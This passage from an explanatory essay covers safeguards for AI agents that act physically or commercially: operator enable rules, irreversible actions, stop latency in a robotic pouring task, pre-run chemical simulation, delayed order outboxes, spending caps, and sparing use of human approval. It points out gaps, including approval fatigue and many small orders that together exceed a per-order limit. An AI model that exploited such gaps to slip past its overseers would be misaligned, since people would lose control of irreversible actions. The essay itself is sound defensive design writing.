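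Door interlocks could make it fairly safe for the agent to work overnight without an operator, on an empty stage behind locked doors. However, this would fall outside the rules of the European draft, which requires an operator to enable the movement throughout.

### Actions that have no brake

If an agent sends a batten to the wrong height, the operator can stop the batten and send it back. Other actions cannot be undone once a supplier has shipped an order, a drone has dropped its parcel, or a chemical has reached the drain. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that a wrong command to a laboratory can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or create a safety hazard.

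A stop command may also come too late to prevent part of an action. In Xu and colleagues' pouring task, about 0.8 grams of water still arrived after the robot stopped pouring, although the task allowed an error of only 0.5 grams. The agent measured this and began stopping earlier, much as an engineer places a limit switch short of an obstruction. It could learn from a few spoiled attempts because it was pouring water, but even the first mistake with a toxic liquid might be an accident.

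Protection therefore has to act before the release. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a system that simulates each procedure before running it and rejects combinations of chemicals that could react dangerously. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their own checks are "operational rather than chemical". The checks determine whether a request may reach the instrument, not whether the experiment is hazardous.

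A delay gives people a chance to intervene. For example, an order can wait in an outbox for half an hour before it goes to the supplier, so that anyone responsible can cancel it. The software also needs a limit on total spending, because an agent that may spend up to €50 per order without approval could still spend €5,000 on a hundred orders.

Human approval works best if the agent requests it rarely. At 10 seconds each, approving all 465 function calls in Toronto would have taken a researcher about 78 minutes, and the researcher would probably have started approving calls without reading them. Approving only the 20 injections in the planned campaign would have taken just over 3 minutes. Designers should reserve approval for calls that people cannot reverse.

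The most dependable limit for chemicals is physical. A pump connected to a 50-millilitre bottle cannot release 5 litres, whatever the agent requests, just as a hoist's motor cannot pull much harder than its stall torque allows. If even 50 millilitres could seriously injure someone, a person should open the valve.
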